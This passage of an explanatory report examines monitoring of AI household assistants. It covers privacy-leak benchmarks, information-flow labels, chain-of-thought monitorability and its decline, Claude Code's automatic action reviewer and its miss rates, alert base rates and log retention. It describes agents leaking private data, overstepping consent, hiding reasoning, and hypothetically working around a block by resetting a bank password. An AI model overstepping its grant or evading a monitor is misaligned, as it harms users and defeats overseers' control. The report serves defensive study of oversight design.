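| Type of information | Leaked |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Credit-card information | 17.1% |

A filter that looks for card numbers and Social Security numbers would therefore miss the most frequent leaks. It is still worth having because it is easy to build, and because one leaked card number can do more harm than many leaked preferences.

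Leaks are also more common when an agent writes freely. In Zharmagambetov and colleagues' test, at least one model leaked in 89 of 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A monitor with limited time should check the household assistant's emails before its payment forms. The recipient makes some difference too. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, found more leaks in messages to superiors than to subordinates, and generally fewer in messages to outsiders than to colleagues.

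Standing permission gives an agent many chances to leak, and an agent that handles a task properly once may still leak the next time. In Staab and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on 10.5% of steps, but it got through only 52.9% of the sequences, which average six tasks, without a leak. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first run and in 46.0% on at least one of the five.

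### Do instructions help?

A general instruction to protect privacy does little to prevent leaks. When Staab and colleagues added one for three models, the share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

More specific instructions did much better in Goel and Gurevych's test. One told the agent to list the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing anything. Averaged over three models, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks, and the share of tasks in which the agents included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The two studies used different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in results. Even so, it takes very little extra work for an agent to state who will read a message before writing it.

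Goel and Gurevych also tested a setup closer to an outside monitor, in which a separate model removed sensitive details from each draft without access to the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of all tasks, but the share of replies that contained everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter also deleted details that the recipient needed. A monitor needs information about the message's purpose to distinguish those details from leaks. *Say Something Else* (2026) similarly argues that neither fixed filters nor a user's advance list of sensitive details is enough, because an agent has to work out how much information serves the purpose of the message.

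### Can a model recognise an improper flow?

People can't read everything that agents send, so the monitor will often be another model. Models are good at spotting leaks when somebody has written down what must stay private. Guo and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.4, the list of protected items and forbidden recipients for each task, and required it to name the leaked item, where it went and at which step. Its verdict matched a human's on 46 of 50 tasks. Goel and Gurevych's scorer, which combines text matching with a model judge, also agreed closely with two human annotators.

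These results show that a model can find listed items in a message even when the agent has paraphrased them. But a household monitor has no such list, and Guo and colleagues credit much of their judge's accuracy to the clear rules it received.

Models can also draft the rules for what to protect. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, a model proposed sensitive items, judged them from the viewpoints of a strict, a pragmatic and a relaxed person, and kept only those on which all three agreed. It also checked the rules against a privacy law. A human annotator agreed with 94.3% of the protected items. The disagreements included whether a bank manager should learn what a withdrawal is for and whether hotel staff should know a guest's preferences. A monitor in a real mailbox would face more cases like these, because the benchmark had already excluded most of the disputed items.

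*PrivacyFlow* is closer to the household monitor's position because it must infer the norms itself. For each planned disclosure, it records where the information came from, whom it is about and the agent's reason for sending it, then predicts what the recipient could work out from it. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it eliminated 382 of 617 leaks, about 62%, and introduced 57 new ones. Some of the eliminated and new leaks are due to chance, since agents behave differently between runs.

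In half of the 200 remaining failures that Staab and colleagues classified, the agent gave more detail than necessary, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a ZIP code. Other failures came from what the recipient could infer. A monitor that searches outgoing mail for diagnoses would miss the phrase "medical hardship", which is vague to most readers but can reveal a good deal to a hospital that is owed money and also holds the patient's records.

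The protection also lowered agents' average task performance, from 0.970 to 0.942 (out of 1) for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.902 to 0.716 for DeepSeek V3.2. A mailbox may make the judgement even harder, because it mixes many contexts. *IDP-Bench* cites an earlier benchmark, CI-Bench, in which models could identify the context but struggled when a conversation covered several topics or switched between contexts.

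### Labels that travel with the data

A model judge can be wrong, and a clever message may deceive it. Information-flow control replaces part of the model's judgement with rules that ordinary software enforces. The software labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as the agent processes the data, and checks it before any data leaves the system.

In a simple version, the label on a piece of data x is R(x), the set of people who may receive it. If the agent produces a text z from x and y, then

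R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

so z may go only to people who may receive both. Suppose the label on the electricity bill allows the user and the electricity company, and the label on the hospital letter allows the user and the hospital. An email that the assistant writes from both may go only to the user. The software will stop it from reaching the electricity company even if the assistant has turned "heart operation" into "a difficult month", which a search for medical words would miss.

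The same rule blocks harmless messages. If one model reads both the bill and the letter, the software may have to treat everything the model writes afterwards as depending on both. The assistant then can't ask the electricity company about a meter reading, because it has also read the letter.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, reduces this problem by separating planning from data processing. According to Zhou and Zhang, its interpreter (a program that carries out the plan step by step) tracks which values each result depends on and checks the rules whenever the agent calls a tool. For the household bill, the plan might be to find the latest bill, extract the amount and pay it to the saved payee. The payment then depends on the bill but not on the hospital letter, even if the assistant came across both.

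Labels can also record how far to trust a source. Fides, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tracks this along with confidentiality. An agent could then take the payment amount from an emailed bill, but not the payee. Later systems extend the tracking. GAAP keeps a record across tasks of what the agent has disclosed, and SPIDES carries labels from parts of a web page to what the agent types and clicks.

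The guarantee can be very strong. For a system called LLMbda, computer-checked proofs establish a limit on how far a change in protected data can affect what outsiders see. But the guarantee holds only if the labels and release rules are right and the software tracks every route by which data can leave. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same, which would make its old description wrong.

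Someone also has to decide who belongs in each set, which again depends on norms. A set of recipients can't express "the airline may have the passport scan for this booking but not for advertising". A fuller label could state the purpose, but the software can't enforce it once the airline has the file.

Strict separation prevents the agent from completing tasks that it can't plan before it reads. If the user writes "do whatever the letter from the electricity company asks", the steps depend on a letter that anyone could have forged, so the agent can't follow even legitimate instructions in it. A rule can make an exception by letting less trusted data influence a protected decision, or by releasing restricted data to a particular recipient. Each exception lets the agent complete some of these tasks but weakens the guarantee. APPA, a newer system, instead continues the work in an isolated branch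 when a restriction blocks the original route.

*PrivacyFlow*, by Staab and colleagues, tells the agent which information it may share but doesn't enforce the list, partly because rigid plans work badly when something unexpected happens. A household can use both strict labels and a model judge. Strict labels suit passport scans, login codes and tax returns, which have few proper recipients and would do great harm if they leaked. A model judge can handle family news and hotel preferences, for which nobody could write the rules in advance.

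### Does the monitor override the user's choice?

The household user said yes to everything, so a monitor that blocks an information flow for departing from the norm seems to replace her decision with other people's customs.

Nissenbaum's theory partly supports this objection. She treats consent as only one of many possible terms of transmission, and criticises "notice and choice", the practice of treating any use of data as acceptable if people were told about it and could refuse. She also accepts that the purposes of a setting can outweigh the subject's own wishes, as when doctors report a communicable disease. She acknowledges the criticism that established norms may simply suit the powerful. The monitor could stop an agent from mentioning a user's illness even if she talks about it freely herself.

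The reply is that her grant of "full access" lets the assistant reach the passport scan but doesn't specify who else may receive it, for what purpose or on what terms. Nissenbaum argues that people interpret such incomplete descriptions of an information flow differently. When the monitor holds back the scan, it fills a gap in her instruction, much as anyone interpreting a broad permission must.

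This reply works only when the user's instructions leave open what to share or with whom. If she writes "send my passport scan to this hotel", she has named the document and the recipient, so the monitor should let the scan go. At most, it should warn her if the address doesn't belong to the hotel. She should also be able to set lasting exceptions, such as "you may tell anyone about my diabetes". These should override the usual norm, but only for her own information, so she couldn't make an exception for her sister's divorce.

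If the monitor still lacks information, it can ask the user, though how often it asks depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5.4, *PrivacyFlow* consulted a simulated user on 89.4% of steps, which would make an assistant nearly useless. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it did so on 3.1%. Both avoided a detected leak on about 95% of steps, even without credit for the user's approvals, so a monitor can protect the user's information without asking questions at every step.

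## What should a monitor do about sensitive information an agent plans to use?

Suppose the $120 electricity bill is due on Friday and the household user's current account has fallen to $70. The assistant sees $20,000 in savings and plans to use some of it to cover the $50 shortfall. A monitor that reviews only completed actions would detect a mistake too late to prevent it. One that reviews plans can step in earlier, but its evidence is weaker because the assistant may still change course.

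### Where a plan shows

The assistant might write out its plan for the user, such as checking the balance, moving $50 from savings and paying the bill. It might also work through the problem in its reasoning text, or chain of thought, which many models produce before they answer or act. It then drafts a tool call, the exact instruction for the bank's software to carry out.

A written plan is the easiest to read but the least binding. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, because the agent learns what the task requires as it works. The assistant, for example, couldn't have listed a transfer from savings before it saw the balance. A plan is a good guide to what the agent will do only if software enforces it, as MiniScope does by blocking calls outside the scopes the plan required.

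An agent's reasoning can reveal more than its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training rewards a model for its final answer and doesn't directly supervise the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain intentions that training discourages in the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitors in 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped, though less if the monitor saw the reply without the reasoning behind it.

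An agent's written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned. It is also becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports, from the UK government's pre-release tests of models, that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than expected. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra already reasons less in visible text.

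Training may undo some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to read. For now, if the assistant's reasoning doesn't mention the savings, that is only weak evidence that it won't touch them.

A drafted tool call is the best evidence of what will happen, because the bank's software will do what the call specifies. But it comes at the last moment and doesn't show the reason for the action. It can also go out of date if the action is delayed. If the assistant schedules the transfer for Friday and the user's salary arrives on Thursday, she no longer needs the transfer.

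Monitors typically review both an agent's actions and its reasoning, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A household monitor could use the reasoning to decide where to look and the tool call to decide whether to intervene.

### From a mention to a transfer

The same $20,000 can appear at four stages of the assistant's work:

| What the assistant writes or does | Stage | What the monitor should do |
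|---|---|---|
| "Savings balance: $20,000." | Mention | Nothing, if the task gave it a reason to look |
| "I could draw on savings, use the card or ask her." | Consideration | Nothing |
| "I'll move $50 from savings, then pay." | Intention | Compare the plan with what she allowed |
| It submits the transfer. | Use | Check the exact call before it runs, and log it |

The blanket grant gives the assistant access to the savings, so it breaks no rule by mentioning them or considering their use. Considering an option is often part of behaving well, because an agent usually has to name an option before it can reject it. If the monitor stopped the assistant at "I could draw on savings", it might cut off the next line, "but she never mentioned them, so I'll ask".

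A monitor should check an intention because the assistant has decided what to do and its next step could cause harm. The monitor has to check whether the assistant is authorized to take that action, since the grant has already settled what it can access. The $50 transfer probably passes, even if the grant is read narrowly.

Now suppose the assistant plans to email the electricity company to ask for more time, and to attach a savings statement as proof that the user can pay. The information, the task and the grant are the same, but the monitor should stop this email because the company would learn how much money she has, which paying a bill doesn't normally involve.

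An assistant can also use information without taking any visible action. It might see the $20,000 balance, conclude that a late fee wouldn't matter to someone with that much money, and leave the bill unpaid. Leaving the bill unpaid involves no tool call for a monitor to review. The assistant's reasoning might be the only evidence that the balance affected its decision, which is a good reason to read it.

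### Private data in the reasoning

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles containing 26 facts each, such as age and health conditions. They asked the models whether to share a particular fact in a particular situation, such as a restaurant booking, and told them to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the facts. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of cases or fewer, and the eighth in 5%. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts, depending on the model.

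In about three-quarters of the leaks in reasoning that Green and colleagues examined, the model had simply recalled a single fact and written it down, such as the user's age when a question asked about it. Leaks in final answers had different causes, most often that the model had misjudged what the situation called for.

Private data can leak more in a model's reasoning while leaking less in its final answers. When Green and colleagues made three models reason six times as long, private data appeared in the reasoning more often, by 12 percentage points on average. The final answers leaked less, by about 10 points, though two of the models also withheld more of the facts they should have shared. A monitor that counted mentions of private data would have rated the models as more dangerous even though they were disclosing less.

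These were open models from 2025 or earlier, and the main test asked about personal facts directly. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, which were given three invented personal records and a rule to disclose each one only to the person it concerned. Protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model. In one case, the model wrote out another patient's social security number while reasoning that it must not disclose it, then refused the request. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference.

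A monitor that looks for mentions of personal data also misses disclosures that contain none. When asked whether another person was born before the user, Gemma 4 31B answered correctly in 96% of cases, and a "yes" tells the user that the person is older. Even a refusal can disclose information. Qwen3 32B refused to say whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who didn't.

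*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) shows how poorly one kind of leak predicts the other. It tested four models on 1,000 cases each, in which an agent could reach a sensitive conclusion by combining scattered pieces of information:

| | Answer leaked | Answer didn't leak |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning leaked | 2,855 | 440 |
| Reasoning didn't leak | 402 | 303 |

A monitor that flagged every leak in the reasoning would have caught 88% of the leaking answers, but it would also have flagged 59% of the answers that didn't leak (440 of 743). The benchmark is designed to provoke leaks, so in ordinary use a much larger share of the flags would be false.

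Developers could try to keep private data out of the reasoning. When Green and colleagues replaced private facts with placeholders before the model answered, its usefulness fell by 8 points on average and the privacy of its answers rose by only 3. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) reports much less exposure of private data with little loss of usefulness. Instructions worked best for the strongest models, while weaker ones needed extra training. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) instead trains models to follow instructions of any kind in their reasoning, using examples unrelated to privacy.

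Training a model to leave sensitive details out of its reasoning could make monitoring harder, because a model that can leave out a bank balance on request can presumably leave out other things too. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring because it helps keep the reasoning informative. Placeholders are a reasonable compromise. For example, "move $50 from savings" shows the monitor what the assistant intends without the balance or the account number.

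### How Claude Code reviews an action

Claude Code's automatic reviewer takes a different approach and ignores the agent's reasoning. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, a review goes like this:

1. Fixed rules let through tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse. The user's own standing permissions also apply, except those broad enough to let any code run.
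2. Other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything else the agent wrote and everything its tools returned.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to lean towards blocking.
4. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and this time reasons before deciding. It checks the action against the list of things to block, then against the exceptions, and then against what the user asked for.
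5. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block.

Anthropic hides the agent's own text from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user "implicitly approved" it earlier. Hiding tool results keeps instructions planted in files or web pages from reaching the classifier, and a separate scan warns the agent about those instructions. The classifier was worse at catching oversteps when Anthropic showed it everything. It missed the fewest oversteps when it saw only tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

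The classifier does not treat an action as authorised just because it is connected to the user's goal. For example, it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. It also checks any work the agent passes to a second agent. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the second agent, so an unauthorised step would be harder to recognise after the handover.

Anthropic measured errors on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real oversteps and 1,000 simulated attempts to send data out:

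| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for a user whose agent is trying to help, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged consent, because it found something that looked like approval and didn't check whether it covered the action. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hadn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

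The classifier did better in later tests. According to Anthropic, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment, compared with the 13.6% that paid testers refused. Its block rate also stayed the same in long sessions. Anthropic has since added rules on where secrets and confidential information may go, and the classifier now checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

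### From code to bank accounts

Anthropic has extended automatic review to other apps, such as Claude Science, which can now run code and call connectors without the user approving every step (Anthropic, 2026). But several design choices in automatic review depend on features of coding that household accounts don't share.

Claude Code lets the agent read files without review because reading changes nothing. In a mailbox, the same rule would let the assistant open ten years of email before the classifier checked anything. Edits inside the project folder are exempt because version control can undo them, but there is no equivalent way to undo a payment that has reached a stranger. The folder also gives the classifier a default boundary between inside and outside. A household has no such boundary, since the bank, the doctor and the user's sister are all outsiders who should receive some of the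 user's information.

The missing tool results also matter more for payments. In the savings case, the classifier would receive the user's request to pay the bill and the call to move $50 from savings, but not the $70 balance, so it couldn't check whether there was a real shortfall. It also couldn't check whether the account number for the payment came from an earlier bill or a fraudulent email. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for protection against planted instructions. A banking version could keep that protection and still check the transfer and the payment if the bank supplied a few verified facts directly to the classifier, such as the balance and whether the user had paid this account before.

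The most serious difficulty is the blanket grant. The classifier already mistakes narrow approvals for broad ones, and "you have full access" looks like approval for anything. Anthropic's default rule would help, because it treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. Applied strictly, the rule would block even the $50 transfer, and the assistant would have to ask for approval.

### Other ways to check an action against a request

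OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, compared the two modes on 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, running each ten times. With automatic review, none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Without review, the rates were 0.09% and 19.03%. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, but so few worked against Claude without review that the comparison is better evidence about the models than about their reviewers. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

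OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain of checks that the company uses for its own internal agents. The chain starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. A household could use such a chain to detect gradual changes, such as an assistant reading more mail each week. But an instant payment would go through before the investigation finished, unless the first check could hold it.

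Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that run narrower checks. Task Shield checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. The $50 transfer does, and so would attaching the savings statement to a request for more time, but an action can contribute to the task without being permitted. ToolFence checks where the sensitive values in a call came from, which would help with a payee taken from a suspicious email. Bounded Agents keeps a history and a budget for the session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions, so it could stop a series of small transfers that each look harmless. Progent would require approval for the $50 transfer unless its rules already allowed it.

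None of these systems would be enough for the household. A sensible combination would use fixed software to check the amount, the source of the payee and the running total, and a model to judge whether the user's words authorize the action.

### Five responses

Once a monitor objects to a plan, it can do any of the following, from mildest to most severe:

- **Log** the action and let it go ahead.
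- **Ask** the user, and go ahead if she agrees.
- **Hold** the action until somebody has verified a fact, such as the payee's account number. The user's yes isn't enough, since the same fake bill may have fooled her.
- **Block** the action but let the assistant look for another way.
- **Withdraw** the assistant's access.

The response should depend mainly on whether the user could undo the action, and also on how strong the evidence is. Variations on the savings case show how this works:

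| The assistant's plan | Can she undo it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Move $50 from savings to the current account | Yes | Log it and tell her |
| Move $50 from a savings account that charges for early withdrawal | The transfer, but not the charge | Ask |
| Pay $120 from savings to an account named in a new email | Probably not | Hold |
| Send the electricity company a savings statement | No | Block, and suggest asking for more time without it |
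| Reset the bank password through her mailbox after a block | The password, but not what happens in the meantime | Withdraw access to the bank and the mailbox |

The last row differs because the assistant has tried to get around a decision. A single attempt might still be a clumsy effort to pay a bill on time, but the monitor can no longer rely on the milder responses if the assistant works around them.

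The monitor's own mistakes can also be hard to undo. A mistaken log entry does almost no harm, and a mistaken block usually means one retry. But withdrawing access halfway through a task may leave $50 moved and the bill unpaid. The monitor should therefore withdraw access only when the evidence is strong, or start by suspending only payments, which the user can reverse with one tap.

### Nine real alerts and a hundred false ones

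Even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if improper actions are rare. Suppose an assistant takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are improper, and the monitor catches 90% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so about one alert in 12 is correct.

In general, if a share π of actions is improper, the monitor catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alerts that are right is

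πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Claude Code's published rates for real oversteps and harmless actions give these results for the same 10,000 actions:

| Monitor | Improper actions caught, of 10 | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Claude Code, quick decision only | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alerts and one correct alert, which is worthwhile if every alert interrupts somebody.

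A monitor that flags every mention of private data does far worse. The models Green and colleagues tested mentioned private data in about half of their reasoning. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 5,000 false alerts to catch at most 10 improper actions. Household tasks involve personal facts less often than those tests did, but even if only a tenth of harmless actions included a mention, the monitor would still raise 999 false alerts.

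The result also depends heavily on how common improper actions are. If they made up 1 in 100 actions, almost half of the alerts from the monitor in the first row would be correct. Nobody has published a rate for household assistants, so a developer would have to estimate one by reviewing a random sample of actions, including some that the monitor didn't flag.

An alert that is right one time in 12 is a good enough reason to log an action or have the assistant try another way. It is a poor reason to withdraw access, because the user would lose her assistant eleven times unnecessarily for every time it was justified. If the assistant takes 100 actions a day, the 109 alerts come to about one a day. The user could tolerate being asked about each one, but she would soon learn that the answer is nearly always yes.

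The monitor can be stricter about some actions than others. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions would send money or documents to someone new. The monitor could stop any of those that the quick decision flags, and use both stages for the rest. If the coding figures held for a household, this would add about 16 false alerts in 100 days and cut the share of oversteps missed among those 200 actions from 17% to 6.6%.

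## What may the monitor itself see, keep and report?

A monitor has to see the payee's account number, the email the bill came in and the accounts the household user has paid before to tell a real electricity bill from a fake one. It also has to recognise the hospital letter to stop the agent from sending it to the electricity company. A useful monitor therefore reads much of the private material it protects, and its log becomes a second copy of that material.

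A log of flagged actions may be more convenient for a thief than the mailbox itself, because it collects the sensitive passages in one place. In the mailbox, the hospital letter sits among ten years of email. The log can also outlast the letter, because deleting an email doesn't delete the record of an agent reading it. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises a similar worry, that agents will generate new datasets about people and store them where those people can't reach them. Courts can also demand logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that a court in the New York Times copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including ones users had erased.

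Keeping no log is also a poor option. Ibrahim and Li argue that nobody can prevent all misuse by agents whose tools and partners keep changing, so systems need a faithful record of every event relevant to authorisation. Without one, a user who disputes a $1,200 payment has little evidence.

### Who can run it

| Who runs the monitor | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user, on her own device | What the agent does on that device, and her files for comparison | Work on the provider's servers, and patterns across users |
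| The AI provider | Her instructions and the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results | Whether other banks suspect the payee, and what a thief does elsewhere with a stolen token |
| Her employer | Work accounts, and whatever logs the provider supplies | Her private accounts, unless she connects them to a work assistant |
| Her bank | Payments, payees and fraud reports from other customers | Her instruction, the bill and the rest of the mailbox |

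The provider can see the most of what an agent does, but it also has an interest in concluding that its product behaved well. A monitor on the user's phone avoids that conflict of interest, though it may have access to little of the agent's activity. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer, with a separate check before they act. A monitor on the phone could review their work only if OpenAI sent it a record.

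The compliance logs for employers using ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, included conversations about agent tasks but not the agent's individual actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. An employer could read a request to pay an invoice but couldn't see in the logs which pages the agent opened to pay it.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reported that six banks called in September for AI shopping transactions to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for. Such a record would expose a $1,200 payment made on a $120 instruction. But if the household user wrote "pay the electricity, money is tight since my operation", the bank doesn't need the second half. It can check the payment against a signed limit that gives the payee and a maximum amount.

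Luitel's proposed shared task reference would contain no name or account number. Even a random label can link someone's activity across services, so Luitel wants the reference to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

### What providers keep, and when staff may look

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that saved conversations stay until the user deletes them, and that OpenAI then schedules them for removal within 30 days. Deleting a conversation does not delete files saved to the user's library, so a copy of her tax return stored there would remain.

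Agents that operate a browser produce more revealing records. ChatGPT agent took screenshots to navigate web pages, so a visit to the bank's website could leave a picture of the balance. OpenAI kept the screenshots and browsing history with the conversation and allowed itself 90 days to remove them after deletion. The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected any passwords she typed. *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a guide by the consultancy DataNorth, gives the same 90 days for ChatGPT's current cloud browser. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for Claude's consumer plans.

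| Record | How long the company may keep it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversation | Until deletion, then 30 days |
| Text, screenshots and session data from ChatGPT's cloud browser | 90 days after deletion |
| Claude conversation | 30 days after deletion |
| Claude conversation that safety systems flag as breaking the usage policy | 2 years |
| Safety scores for that conversation | 7 years |
| Claude conversation the user allows Anthropic to train on | 5 years, in de-identified form |

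Both companies make exceptions, for example where the law requires longer storage. The two-year period also means the monitor's mistakes can affect privacy. If a safety system wrongly flags the conversation in which the assistant opened the hospital letter, the letter could stay on file long after the user has deleted every copy she can see.

A limited number of OpenAI staff and contractors may open consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, fix faults, handle legal matters, or improve models unless the user has opted out of that last use. OpenAI logs every access and asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. That advice suits a chatbot, where the user chooses what to type, but the household user may never learn that her assistant brought the letter into the conversation.

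Some businesses get stricter terms. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when a safety system has flagged them, and a log that reviewers can't alter records each access. These terms were written for organisations that previously had Anthropic keep nothing but, from June 2026, had to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. Anthropic's reason for the storage is that some misuse shows only across many requests, such as hundreds of small variations on a forbidden prompt. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent overstepping: it keeps acting after someone has told it to stop, which a check of one action at a time could easily miss.

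Both companies have since designed ways to look for patterns while the customer holds the data. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* explains that in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a classifier or sampling rule selects an interaction, which the software encrypts and writes to the customer's own storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement in which flags go straight to the customer's staff.

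*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", because the scanning software still has to read the data. Investigations also become harder. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) points out that such signals aren't a forensic record, and that the customer has to take over the work of investigating.

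Unlike a bank, a household has no security team for that work. OpenAI's system also doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A household version would need somewhere to store the log. The user's cloud drive would be a bad place because her assistant can read, edit and delete every file on it.

### Legal limits on the log

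Three principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply directly to such logs. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one, so a company that keeps a log to catch oversteps can't automatically use it for advertising. Data minimisation limits the data to what the stated purpose requires. Storage limitation requires the company to delete or anonymise the data once that purpose no longer requires it.

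The GDPR doesn't forbid monitoring, and a log can help a company meet its duty under the regulation to secure personal data. But a company would find it hard to defend keeping everything in case it helps, particularly health data, which has extra protection. The user's sister also has rights over her letters about the divorce, even though she never signed up for the assistant. The regulation covers the provider's log, but mostly not a log the user keeps on her own phone for household purposes.

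The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which card networks impose by contract, forbids merchants and their service providers from storing the three- or four-digit security code after the payment is authorised, even in encrypted form. They may store the card number if they make it unreadable. A monitor can break this rule by accident if it saves a screenshot of a checkout page or logs everything the agent types. Whether the standard binds an AI developer depends on the developer's role in the payment, but any developer can follow the rule by removing the code before writing the log.

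### Recording less

The monitor can **replace a value with a label that shows its type**, so that an account number becomes "bank account A". Software for finding such values is improving, and gentic.news reports a version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that recognises more than 50 types of personal data, up from 8. A label alone would hide a fraudulent payee, so the monitor should compare the real account numbers before masking them for the log.

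The monitor can also keep a fingerprint that shows whether two records involve the same account. A thief could reverse an ordinary hash of a ten-digit account number by trying all ten billion possible values. A keyed function such as HMAC, which Macaroons use, prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere. Masking filters miss phrases such as "medical hardship". They also make some problems harder to detect for a reviewer who later works only from the log, since they may remove the detail that would have made the problem obvious.

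Another method is to **record the event without the content**. An entry such as "10:42, opened a tax return, task: pay electricity bill, nothing sent" shows that the assistant read something it didn't need, but after a theft it wouldn't show which years' returns the thief may have seen. The user could still find out if each entry included a random file reference and her device kept the list of what each reference stands for.

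A short record can still reveal sensitive information. OpenAI says its Atlas browser's memories contain facts and insights from browsing but not full pages. A memory that read "User has a heart condition" would be much shorter than the hospital letter it came from, but would still reveal the most sensitive part.

**Checks on the device** keep the content there and send out only a verdict. A privacy hackathon report that OpenAI published in January includes a proposal for an on-device agent that warns people before they post or submit something. A phone can run only a fairly small model, which will probably miss more than a large one and can't detect that the same fake bill reached a thousand other homes. If the phone is lost, the evidence may be lost too.

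**Summaries over many users** can find that fake bill. Suppose 100,000 assistants each report whether they sent a passport scan to a certain website this week, and the provider releases only the total, plus a random error. Under differential privacy, the standard way to set the error, adding or removing one household may change the probability of any released result by a factor of at most

e^ε

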